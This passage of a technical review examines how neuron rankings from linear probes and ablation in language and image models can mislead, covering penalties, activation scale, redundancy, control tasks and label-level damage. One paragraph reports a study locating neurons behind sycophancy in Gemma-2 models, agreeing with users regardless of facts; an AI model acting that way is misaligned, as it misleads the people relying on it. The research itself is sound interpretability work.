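In BERT, neurons chosen by the ranking do less than two points better than neurons chosen at random. The top neurons are one of many sets that suffice to predict a label, so removing them does not necessarily remove the network's information about that label.

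Fine-tuning can change this. After Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad fine-tuned XLNet to judge whether a sentence answers a question, a probe using the top 5% of neurons still identified parts of speech with 94.7% accuracy, but accuracy with the bottom 5% fell to 10.4%. In BERT, accuracy with the bottom 5% was 93.5% after the same fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning concentrates linguistic information in fewer neurons in XLNet and RoBERTa but not in BERT. The 10.4% accuracy could also be due to the new probe failing to train properly, since training stopped after ten passes through the data.

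### Counting neurons per label

The weight-mass rule also gives a count of neurons for each label, which is one way to measure how uneven the columns of a sensitivity matrix are. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many neurons made up 25% of each label's weight mass in the translation models. Months of the year needed a couple, full stops and question adverbs such as "where" needed fewer than ten, and nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen each.

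These counts depend on the chosen share. In the invented table, every label has one neuron at 25%, but at 75% nouns and verbs have three and articles still have one. The counts also describe the probe's weights, and the bottom neurons can largely replace the top ones. A count of two for months therefore does not mean that only two neurons carry information about months, or that the network would stop recognising months without those two.

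### Four pretrained language models

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020) applied the method to BERT, XLNet, ELMo (an earlier model built from recurrent layers) and a version of ELMo built from transformer layers like BERT's. They joined the activations from all layers into a single list before fitting the probe, so each neuron's weight depended on neurons in other layers as well as its own. For BERT and XLNet, the list has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons.

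They also automated the choice of penalties. For each pair of values λ₁ and λ₂, they computed

S = 0.5 × (A(top) − A(bottom)) − 0.5 × (A(plain) − A(penalised))

A(top) and A(bottom) are the probe's accuracies after masking all but the top or bottom 20% of neurons. A(plain) is the accuracy of a probe without penalties, and A(penalised) is the accuracy with them. The pair with the highest S separates the top and bottom neurons widely while losing little accuracy. Choosing the pair by S makes the search less laborious, but a wide gap between top and bottom neurons in a later masking test is then partly a result of that choice.

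To find how many neurons a task needs, Durrani and colleagues retrained the probe on the top 1% of the ranking, then the top 2%, and so on, until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the accuracy with all neurons. For part-of-speech tagging, about 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons (4%) were enough, with an accuracy of 95.9% compared with 96.0% for the full set. In XLNet, 400 neurons did slightly better than the full set, with 96.5% compared with 96.1%.

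Marking where phrases begin and end took more neurons in BERT than part-of-speech tagging did, about 1,000, even though it has 22 labels rather than 44. A finer description of each word's grammatical role, with 1,272 labels, took about 1,500. The number of neurons therefore doesn't depend only on the number of labels. Durrani and colleagues attribute the difference to syntax being more complex and more widely distributed across the network.

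In the part-of-speech task, the word "to" and interjections such as "oh" needed few neurons in all four models, while plural proper nouns needed many. Among the phrase labels, particles needed few and the beginnings of verb phrases needed many. These differences are less likely to be accidents of one network because they recur across four models, although all four sets of counts come from the same kind of probe.

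The labels' lists overlapped less in XLNet than in BERT. XLNet needed about as many neurons as BERT for the whole part-of-speech task, but its lists for individual labels were much shorter. If 44 labels divided 400 neurons without sharing, each list would average about nine neurons, compared with about 27 if every neuron appeared on three lists. Shorter lists with a similar total therefore mean less sharing, and Durrani and colleagues conclude that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive to particular labels, while BERT's are each used for several. The penalties for this task were the same in both models, so they don't explain the difference. The comparison covers only one pretrained copy of each model, and another copy of XLNet might share more neurons between labels.

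### Software and recent uses

Much of this work uses NeuroX, an open-source toolkit. *NeuroX* (2018) describes an early version that included Linguistic Correlation Analysis, and *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) presents a redesigned Python library with several other ranking methods. The library can also group neurons with similar activations and keep one from each group before fitting a probe, which makes the ranking less redundant. Both penalties in NeuroX's linear probe default to zero, so users who want the elastic net must set them.

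Several studies from 2026 use probe weights to find neurons in language models, but most train the probe to distinguish only two labels. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues, who rank neurons for each label, are an exception. With two labels, only the difference between their weights affects the prediction, so a neuron that is strong evidence for one label is equally strong evidence against the other. Both labels therefore get the same ranking, which hides any asymmetry between them.

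*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses L1 probes to find neurons that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The selected neurons came from many layers, with a high concentration in the last layer. An L1 probe selects fewer neurons than an elastic net, so they are easier to examine one by one, but a different set of the same size might have worked equally well.

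*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares an L1 probe with a method that scores each neuron alone. The single-neuron score is the probability that a random text of one kind, human-written or machine-written, activates the neuron more than a random text of the other kind. The two methods selected mostly different neurons. We would expect this if some neurons are redundant, because scoring neurons separately can select a whole group of near-copies, while an L1 probe may select only one of them. A probe can also give a large weight to a neuron that is useful only in combination with others.

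*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses the ranking to choose which neurons to retrain. The study looked in two Gemma-2 models for neurons behind sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. When the researchers trained a probe on the raw activations, its weights clustered near zero with no outliers, so the ranking had no natural cutoff. They therefore trained the probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. After they converted the weights back to the original neurons, some neurons stood out clearly, and these were largely different from the raw probe's top neurons. The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected neurons.

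## How probe training can create false specialisation

A probe's weights depend partly on how researchers train it. A neuron with probe weights of 2 for cat, 0 for dog and 0 for truck looks specialised for cat, but ordinary training choices can produce weights like these for a neuron that isn't specialised. They can also hide a neuron's specialisation.

### Many sets of weights for the same predictions

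Adding the same number to a neuron's weights for all labels changes every logit by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting 2 from each of the weights above gives 0, −2 and −2. The two versions of the probe make identical predictions, but the neuron appears to matter only for cat in the first, and for dog and truck but not cat in the second.

*Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) explains that the penalty determines which version of the weights training produces. Among versions with the same predictions, the L2 penalty is smallest when the neuron's weights have a mean of zero, and the L1 penalty is smallest when their median is zero. The elastic net gives a result between the two.

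| Penalty | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 and L2, equal strengths | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| L2 only | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

This can change the order of neurons in a label's ranking. Suppose a second neuron has weights of 0, 0.6 and −0.6. Their mean and median are both zero, so no penalty shifts them. The second neuron ranks first for dog in the top two rows of the table, but under L2 alone the first neuron overtakes it, by 0.67 to 0.6. The effect is smaller when there are many labels. With 44 labels, L2 would turn a single weight of 2 into 1.95 and the zeros for the other labels into −0.05.

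With two labels, L2 turns weights of 2 and 0 into 1 and −1, so both labels get the same ranking. L1 alone doesn't guarantee this, because 2 and 0, 1 and −1, and 0 and −2 all have the same absolute total. Without any penalty, the result depends on the probe's random starting weights and the training procedure. Any difference between the two labels' rankings in a two-label probe is therefore meaningless.

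The differences between a neuron's weights don't have this problem. In all three rows of the table, cat minus dog is 2, cat minus truck is 2 and dog minus truck is 0. Researchers who need one number per label can subtract the neuron's mean weight from each of its weights, which gives the same result for any two probes with the same logit differences. After this subtraction, the neuron above would still have −0.67 for dog and truck, so small, equal weights for all the other labels are not evidence that a neuron is shared.

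### The scale of activations

If a neuron's activations become ten times larger, a probe can make the same predictions with weights ten times smaller. If the probe has no penalty, ranking neurons by absolute weight therefore favours those with small activations.

A penalty can reverse this. Suppose neuron A's activation is always ten times neuron B's, and a weight of 2 on B alone would produce the logit effect the probe is trained to produce. A weight of 0.2 on A has the same effect and incurs a smaller penalty, so an L1 penalty gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0. An L2 penalty gives A 0.198 and B 0.02. In both cases A ranks far above B by weight, although the two neurons carry the same information.

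Without a penalty, rescaling a neuron's activations multiplies all its weights by the same factor, so it can't make a shared neuron look specialised. But it can move the neuron up or down every label's list and change how many neurons make up a given share of a label's weight mass. The usual remedy is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training, and Friedman and colleagues assume inputs scaled this way when deriving their method. A neuron that is almost always inactive has a tiny standard deviation, so dividing by it greatly magnifies its few activations. Discarding such neurons first is safer.

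### Duplicate neurons

Suppose ten identical neurons identify dogs, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 for that label. An L1 penalty may put all the weight on one of the ten, while an L2 penalty gives each of them 0.2. Reaching 75% of the weight for dog then takes one neuron under L1 and eight under L2, although the network is the same. The L2 probe also ranks each dog neuron below any neuron with a weight of 0.3 for dog, even if that neuron is much less useful than the ten together.

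L1 also limits the number of neurons a probe can select. Friedman and colleagues fitted two-label classifiers to data on 3,571 genes from 72 leukaemia samples. With L1, a classifier could use at most 72 genes, the same as the number of samples, whereas with L2 it used all 3,571. A short list of neurons from an L1 probe may therefore reflect a shortage of training examples.

The choice of penalty strongly affects which neurons a probe selects. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared the top 10 to 50 neurons that different methods selected for parts of speech in BERT. Three of the methods train the same kind of linear probe and differ only in the penalty. Of these, the elastic net and L1 agreed on up to 64% of neurons, but L2 shared at most 29% with any other method.

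Researchers can guard against false specialisation by fitting the probe with more than one penalty and calling a label localised only if its list of neurons stays short under all of them. They can also count groups of near-identical neurons, which NeuroX can find, instead of single neurons.

### Neurons that cancel noise

A neuron that carries no information about a label can get a large weight because it cancels noise in another neuron. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe this problem in brain research, where scientists often use classifier weights to infer which parts of the brain are involved in a task. Suppose two neurons have the activations

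x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where s is a signal that identifies the label and d is unrelated noise. The probe can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, so it gives the neurons weights of 1 and −1. A ranking by absolute weight puts them level, although the second neuron reveals nothing about the label.

A probe can even give the uninformative neuron the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a mean of 1.5 for one label and −1.5 for the other, while the second has a mean of zero for both. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

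To correct for this, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. If s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 4, the matrix for x₁ and x₂ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). The corrected scores are

5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 for x₁

4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0 for x₂

so only the informative neuron has a score above zero. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same correction to find which connections between brain regions distinguish different conditions. The neuron rankings of Dalvi and colleagues use uncorrected weights.

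For several outputs at once, the full formula is

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

where W holds the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Σₛ is that of the probe's outputs. This doesn't work directly for the logits of a softmax probe with an L2 penalty. Each neuron's weights sum to zero, so the logits always have the same total and Σₛ has no inverse.

Haufe and colleagues also give a shortcut, which is to use the covariance between each neuron's activation and the label itself. For a label that makes up a share p of the examples, this covariance is

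p(1 − p) × (mean activation on the label − mean activation on the rest)

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every neuron, so the corrected ranking for a label is a ranking by difference in means, which doesn't require a probe.

The uncorrected weights still contain useful information. Without x₂, the probe could no longer remove the noise from x₁ and would make more mistakes. If the network's own later layers cancel noise in the same way, silencing x₂ would cause the network to make more mistakes too, but the corrected ranking would miss x₂.

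### Rare labels and unstable rankings

When a label has few examples, some neurons will appear to be associated with it by chance. Suppose a layer has 768 independent neurons that carry no information about the label, and each neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1. The largest chance deviation in a neuron's mean activation over n examples is then typically about 3.2/√n. This is 0.1 with 1,000 examples, but 1.0, or one standard deviation, with ten. A probe trained on those ten examples could give that neuron a large weight, making it look specialised.

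When a linear probe reads more neurons than it has training examples, it can usually classify those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Friedman and colleagues note that the weights of an unpenalised probe then grow without limit, because larger weights bring the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The final size of the weights depends on when training stops.

A penalty on the probe's weights prevents this but affects rare labels more than common ones. The loss sums errors over examples, so a label with few examples contributes little to it, yet its weights are penalised as strongly as any other label's. A rare label may therefore look localised under L1 because it keeps only a few non-zero weights, or diffuse under L2 because it has many small ones.

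A basic precaution is to measure the probe's recall for each label on new examples and ignore the rankings for labels it can't recognise. Fan and colleagues excluded labels with fewer than 200 examples. They also trained a separate binary probe for each remaining label, using equal numbers of examples with and without it.

Random seeds can also change a ranking, but only if training stops too early, or if there is no L2 penalty on the weights and many sets of weights fit about equally well. With any L2 penalty, the loss has a single minimum, so probes trained fully on the same data reach the same weights from any starting point. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the ranking would hold for other data. Retraining on different random samples of the data is a better test.

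The overlap between two neuron rankings needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Antverg and Belinkov calculated that two random selections of 100 neurons from 768 share 13 on average, and three random selections share 1.7. Two top-100 lists with 20 neurons in common would therefore overlap only slightly more than random lists.

### Memorising words

A probe can also do well by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. To measure how easily a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label everywhere the word appeared. Because the assignments are arbitrary, a probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the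 control task. This measure is unrelated to a neuron's class selectivity.

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo. Some were linear, and others had a hidden layer of their own.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
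| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The rank-10 probe first compresses the activations into ten numbers. All four probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was much better at memorising. Training on fewer sentences or using a suitable L2 penalty also increased selectivity on parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it did not reliably increase selectivity.

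Even the linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels, so memorisation can affect the rankings described so far, especially for labels that cover few words. In the part-of-speech data that Durrani and colleagues used, the word "to" has a label of its own. A neuron that responds only to "to" would look specialised for that label, and no control task could show whether it represents the label or just the word, because the label covers only that word. For a label with a dozen words, such as months, researchers could compare the number of neurons the probe needs with the number it needs for a random set of a dozen equally common words. If the random set needs as few neurons, the short list for months is not evidence that the network represents months as a category.

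More flexible probes can also make errors specific to a label. Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. The linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the flexible probe combined signs that a word was plural with separate signs that it was a proper noun. If so, the probe itself produced some of the apparent evidence for the label.

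Memorisation also affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. A network's activations contain information about which word they represent, and some representations make words easier to identify than others, so how well a probe learns random labels can also depend on the representation.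 Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks the information.

Control tasks remain standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers have also adapted them to other kinds of shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover an answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

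### Separating the probe from the ranking

Researchers often check a neuron ranking by training a probe on the top neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. They studied grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense in two multilingual language models, M-BERT and XLM-R. For each model, they tested three rankings on 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

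- The linear ranking orders neurons by their mean absolute weight in an elastic-net probe.
- The Gaussian ranking assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. It selects the neuron that best predicts the attribute alone, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on.
- The Probeless ranking trains no probe. It calculates a neuron's mean activation for each label and adds up the absolute differences between every pair of labels. A neuron with means of 10, 9 and 0 scores 1 + 10 + 9 = 20.

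Antverg and Belinkov tested seven neuron rankings with both a linear probe and a Gaussian probe: three rankings in their original order, the same three reversed, and a random one. In almost half of the 156 combinations, every original ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one. In many others, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own ranking. In the rest, the linear probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own, because few of the informative neurons followed a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

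The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity than the linear probe once it had enough neurons, so some of its success came from memorising words. It did unusually well on most of the part-of-speech combinations. Many words in that task are function words such as pronouns, a small set that a probe can easily memorise.

A fairer way to compare neuron rankings is to test them with the same probe. With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. The Gaussian method chooses its first neurons well but can miss good combinations later, because it adds one neuron at a time and never revises its choices.

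All three methods still tend to put informative neurons ahead of uninformative ones. Across the 156 combinations, each probe did significantly better with a normal ranking than with a random one, and better with a random one than with a reversed one. But a probe's high accuracy does not prove that its ranking is better than another probe's.

Fan and colleagues later found that accuracy was a weak test of neuron rankings, even with a single type of probe. On balanced two-way tasks, where guessing scores 50%, a linear probe reached 81% with 30 random neurons from BERT and 92% with 100. It reached 98% with 100 neurons from the L2 ranking and 96% with 100 from the Probeless ranking. They suggest that this kind of test favours rankings that come from a probe.

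### Whether the network uses the neurons

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the models use each ranking's top neurons. They changed those neurons' activations and observed which word the model then predicted. A successful change alters the attribute but keeps the lemma, which is the word's dictionary form. For example, if the attribute is tense, the prediction changes from "sleeps" to "slept". Antverg and Belinkov call this outcome "correct lemma, wrong value".

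Silencing neurons rarely had this effect. In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase the model's errors. When errors did increase, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation.

They had more success with a method they call translation, which moves each selected neuron towards the values typical of another label:

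new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new label − mean for the old label)

The multiplier α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreases to zero for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2 of M-BERT, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons gave the correct lemma with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions. Silencing the same 50 neurons never did this and caused errors of any kind in only 1% of predictions.

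The table shows the share of predictions with the correct lemma but the wrong value, measured at the point where translating more neurons brought little further gain. The number of neurons is in brackets.

| Layer 2 of M-BERT | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |

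Probeless usually had the largest effect in M-BERT and needed fewer neurons, although it was generally the weakest of the three in the probe tests. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that carry information about an attribute overlap with those the model uses for it, but are not the same. Probeless neurons also affected more than the intended attribute. In the Spanish gender example, the total error rate was 49%, so 12% of predictions were wrong in some other way.

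The test probably favours Probeless, which ranks neurons by the same differences in means that determine how far translation moves them. Its advantage largely disappeared in XLM-R, and for English tense in layer 7 the linear ranking reached 34%, compared with 9% for Probeless. A multiplier of 8 may also push activations well outside their normal range. The experiment therefore shows that changing these neurons can change a word's gender, but the model may not depend on them in normal use.

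In every translation experiment too, the normal rankings had more effect than the random and reversed ones, and the reversed rankings had no effect on the model's output.

### Agreement between rankings

Since nobody knows the correct ranking, Fan and colleagues measured how far six methods agree. Three were linear probes, trained with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both. The others were the Gaussian ranking, the Probeless ranking and a score based on how often a neuron's high activations coincide with the label. Their version of Probeless ranks neurons for a single label by difference in means. The table shows each method's average overlap with the others for parts of speech in BERT. Overlap is the number of neurons two lists share divided by the number in either list.

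| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 |
| L1 | 0.240 |
| L2 | 0.177 |
| High-activation score | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| Random | 0.021 |

Every method agreed with the others more than a random ranking did. Probeless and the elastic net shared up to 66% of their top neurons, which is reassuring because one method compares means and the other trains a probe. In the last layer, the elastic net agreed less with the other methods, while Probeless changed little. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last layer to its highly correlated neurons. That explanation would fit the problems with duplicates and noise described above.

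Methods can agree with each other and still be wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outvote a different one, and the elastic net and L1 probes are closely related. A method that found important neurons all the others missed would get a low score.

Another way to compare rankings is to silence the top neurons from each. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) did this for the labels of an emotion classification task in GPT-2 and a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They silenced the top 30% of neurons for a label and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on that label and on the others.

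| Ranking | GPT-2, target label | GPT-2, other labels | Llama, target label | Llama, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net probe | 5.2 | 1.8 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Probeless | 52.4 | 8.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Mean absolute activation | 73.5 | 10.3 | 80.5 | 51.1 |

The probe's neurons mattered least to the target label in both models. In Llama, silencing them harmed the other labels almost as much, so the probe's ranking was hardly specific to the label. But zeroing a large activation is a bigger change than zeroing a small one, so this test favours the ranking by activation size. A probe can give a large weight to a neuron with small activations, and silencing it may do little.

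The replacement value matters for the same reason. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of finding neurons tied to particular languages, and tests them by replacing activations with zero or a mean value. The two replacements had similar effects for most languages but not for English. The English neurons' average activation on English text was within about half a standard deviation of zero, while the averages for the other languages were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations away, so setting the English neurons to zero changed them much less.

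*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026) ranks neurons in a language model's attention heads by two scores. The first is how much a neuron's activation reveals about the label, and the second is how much silencing the neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer. The paper treats the scores as measures of different properties.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scoring methods and a baseline that shuffles neurons between groups within each layer, using a million prompts. It counts a prompt as a success only if a group of neurons tests as both necessary and sufficient for the model's output. Scores based on activation size alone succeeded on 2.7% of prompts and standardised activations on 2.5%, so putting neurons on a common scale made little difference to this test.

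## What removing neurons does to individual labels

Two studies from 2018 silenced single neurons in image classifiers and reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether class-selective neurons matter. One measured the average damage across all labels, and the other measured the damage for each label.

### Selectivity and average damage

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a small fully connected network for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10's ten labels, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They set one neuron at a time to zero, recorded how much the average loss on test images rose, and compared the rise with the neuron's class selectivity index.

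Selective neurons were not especially important in either network, judging by how much the loss rose when they were silenced. The rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information was no better at predicting the rise in loss.

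Networks that generalised poorly depended more on individual neurons. When Morcos and colleagues silenced more and more neurons in random order, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on real ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalised best withstood silencing better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training using their mean and variance over a batch of examples, made networks more robust to silencing and their neurons less selective.

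Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network and that studying them to understand the network could be misleading, but said both points needed further work. They measured damage only as averages across all labels.

### The same ablation, label by label

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, silenced single neurons in AlexNet and ResNet18. They trained each network on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs with 365 scene labels. For every neuron, they recorded the drop in accuracy on each label and the change in overall accuracy.

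One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds mainly to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15.

The test set has the same number of images for every label, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops for the 365 labels. The 23-point drop on "youth hostel" contributes 23/365 = 0.06 points, and the 15-point drop on "bedroom" contributes 15/365 = 0.04. Even if accuracy on one label fell from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365 = 0.27 points.

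Another neuron responds to waterfalls. Removing it lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the three convolutional layers of AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues compared, removing any single neuron changed overall accuracy by less than one point. But for more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one label by more than 10 points.

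Zhou and colleagues also silenced neurons in groups, chosen greedily for each label. They started with the neuron whose removal lowered accuracy on that label most, then kept adding whichever neuron lowered it most next. On average, silencing five neurons lowered the label's accuracy by about 28 points and silencing ten lowered it by more than 40, while silencing random neurons had almost no effect. They appear to have chosen the neurons and measured the damage on the same images, which would exaggerate these drops somewhat.

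### Neurons and random directions

The largest accuracy drop among the 365 classes will be above zero after almost any change to a network, because a few borderline images are likely to change label. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared silencing a neuron with removing a random direction, a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer.

To do this, they multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix, giving a list of the same length where each entry mixes all the neurons. They then set one entry to zero and reversed the rotation before running the rest of the network. If no entry is set to zero, the two rotations cancel and the predictions stay the same.

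In a layer with two neurons, for example, a rotation of 45 degrees turns the activations (4, 0) into two entries of size 2.83. Setting one entry to zero and rotating back gives (2, 2) or (2, −2), depending on which entry was set to zero. The first neuron keeps half its activation, whereas silencing it directly would remove all of it. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, a random direction usually contains only a small part of any one neuron's signal.

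In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last block of ResNet18, silencing neurons reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did, though the difference in overall accuracy was small. Individual neurons were therefore more specialised than random mixtures of neurons.

A carefully chosen combination of neurons might still matter more than any single neuron. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a stricter test of whether a network needs neurons that are selective for a feature, such as curves. If it does, silencing such a neuron should lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. Researchers would then remove a combination of neurons that is selective for the same feature. If that lowers accuracy more, the network relies more on the combination than on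 the single neuron. Zhou and colleagues' control doesn't test this, because it uses random directions, which aren't selected for any feature.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

How much a label depends on one neuron also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues retrained the Places AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, randomly turning off half the channels for each batch of training images. The maximum class accuracy drop became much smaller for every neuron in that layer, and fewer neurons matched a recognisable visual concept. Neurons in the preceding layer became more important to particular labels, which partly offset the change. The retrained network was also 2% less accurate.

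Adding batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers reduced the maximum drops throughout the network but changed overall accuracy little. Two classifiers can therefore have similar accuracy but differ in how much their labels depend on single neurons.

Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost little training accuracy until the share of silenced neurons exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on real labels. A likely reason is that a memorising network makes only enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout used in training.

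### How the two findings fit together

Zhou and colleagues also found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing it reduced overall accuracy, and that removing highly selective neurons tended to reduce it less. But removing these neurons caused the largest drops in accuracy on individual labels.

Suppose that silencing neuron A lowers accuracy on one of 365 labels by 40 percentage points and leaves the rest unchanged, while silencing neuron B lowers accuracy on 100 labels by one point each. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points without A and by 0.27 points without B, so B matters more to the average even though A matters far more to one label.

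A neuron's selectivity also partly predicts which label its removal will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this label from a neuron's selectivity for every label, using neurons from three copies of AlexNet. It was right for 38% of neurons in two other copies, while picking one of the 365 labels at random would be right about 0.3% of the time. Selectivity cannot replace ablation, however, because the prediction was wrong for most neurons.

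### Ranking the whole network or one layer

Amjad and colleagues found that the answer also depends on whether researchers compare neurons across layers. They trained small fully connected networks on images of digits, images of clothing and CIFAR-10, using 35 to 50 copies for each setting. They silenced neurons cumulatively to account for redundancy.

When all the neurons in a digit network were ranked together, silencing those with the least mutual information did more damage than silencing random ones, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. Within a single layer, however, silencing the neurons with the most mutual information generally did more damage than silencing random ones, and silencing those with the least did less.

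This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Neurons in the second layer had more mutual information, but many were redundant. The lowest-ranked neurons were mostly in the first layer, where they detected general features that the second layer needed. The pattern within layers was clear in networks with ReLU activations, but weaker with batch normalisation or sigmoid activations, which range from 0 to 1.

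The CIFAR-10 networks also show that a set of neurons can be sufficient without being necessary. In the 500-neuron last hidden layer, about 100 of the highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to silence about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. In the layer before it, about 70 neurons were active, and these were both sufficient and necessary as a group. These results are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether some labels had more redundancy than others.

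### Twenty neurons for each scene

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether neurons were sufficient and whether they were necessary for each label. They studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the same 365 scene labels, and silenced neurons among the 512 in its last convolutional layer. They ranked the neurons for each label by silencing each one separately and measuring the effect on training images, then tested groups of neurons on new images.

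The four most important neurons for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing these four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for larger groups.

| Neurons silenced | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resort | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resort | 77.7% | 2.1% |

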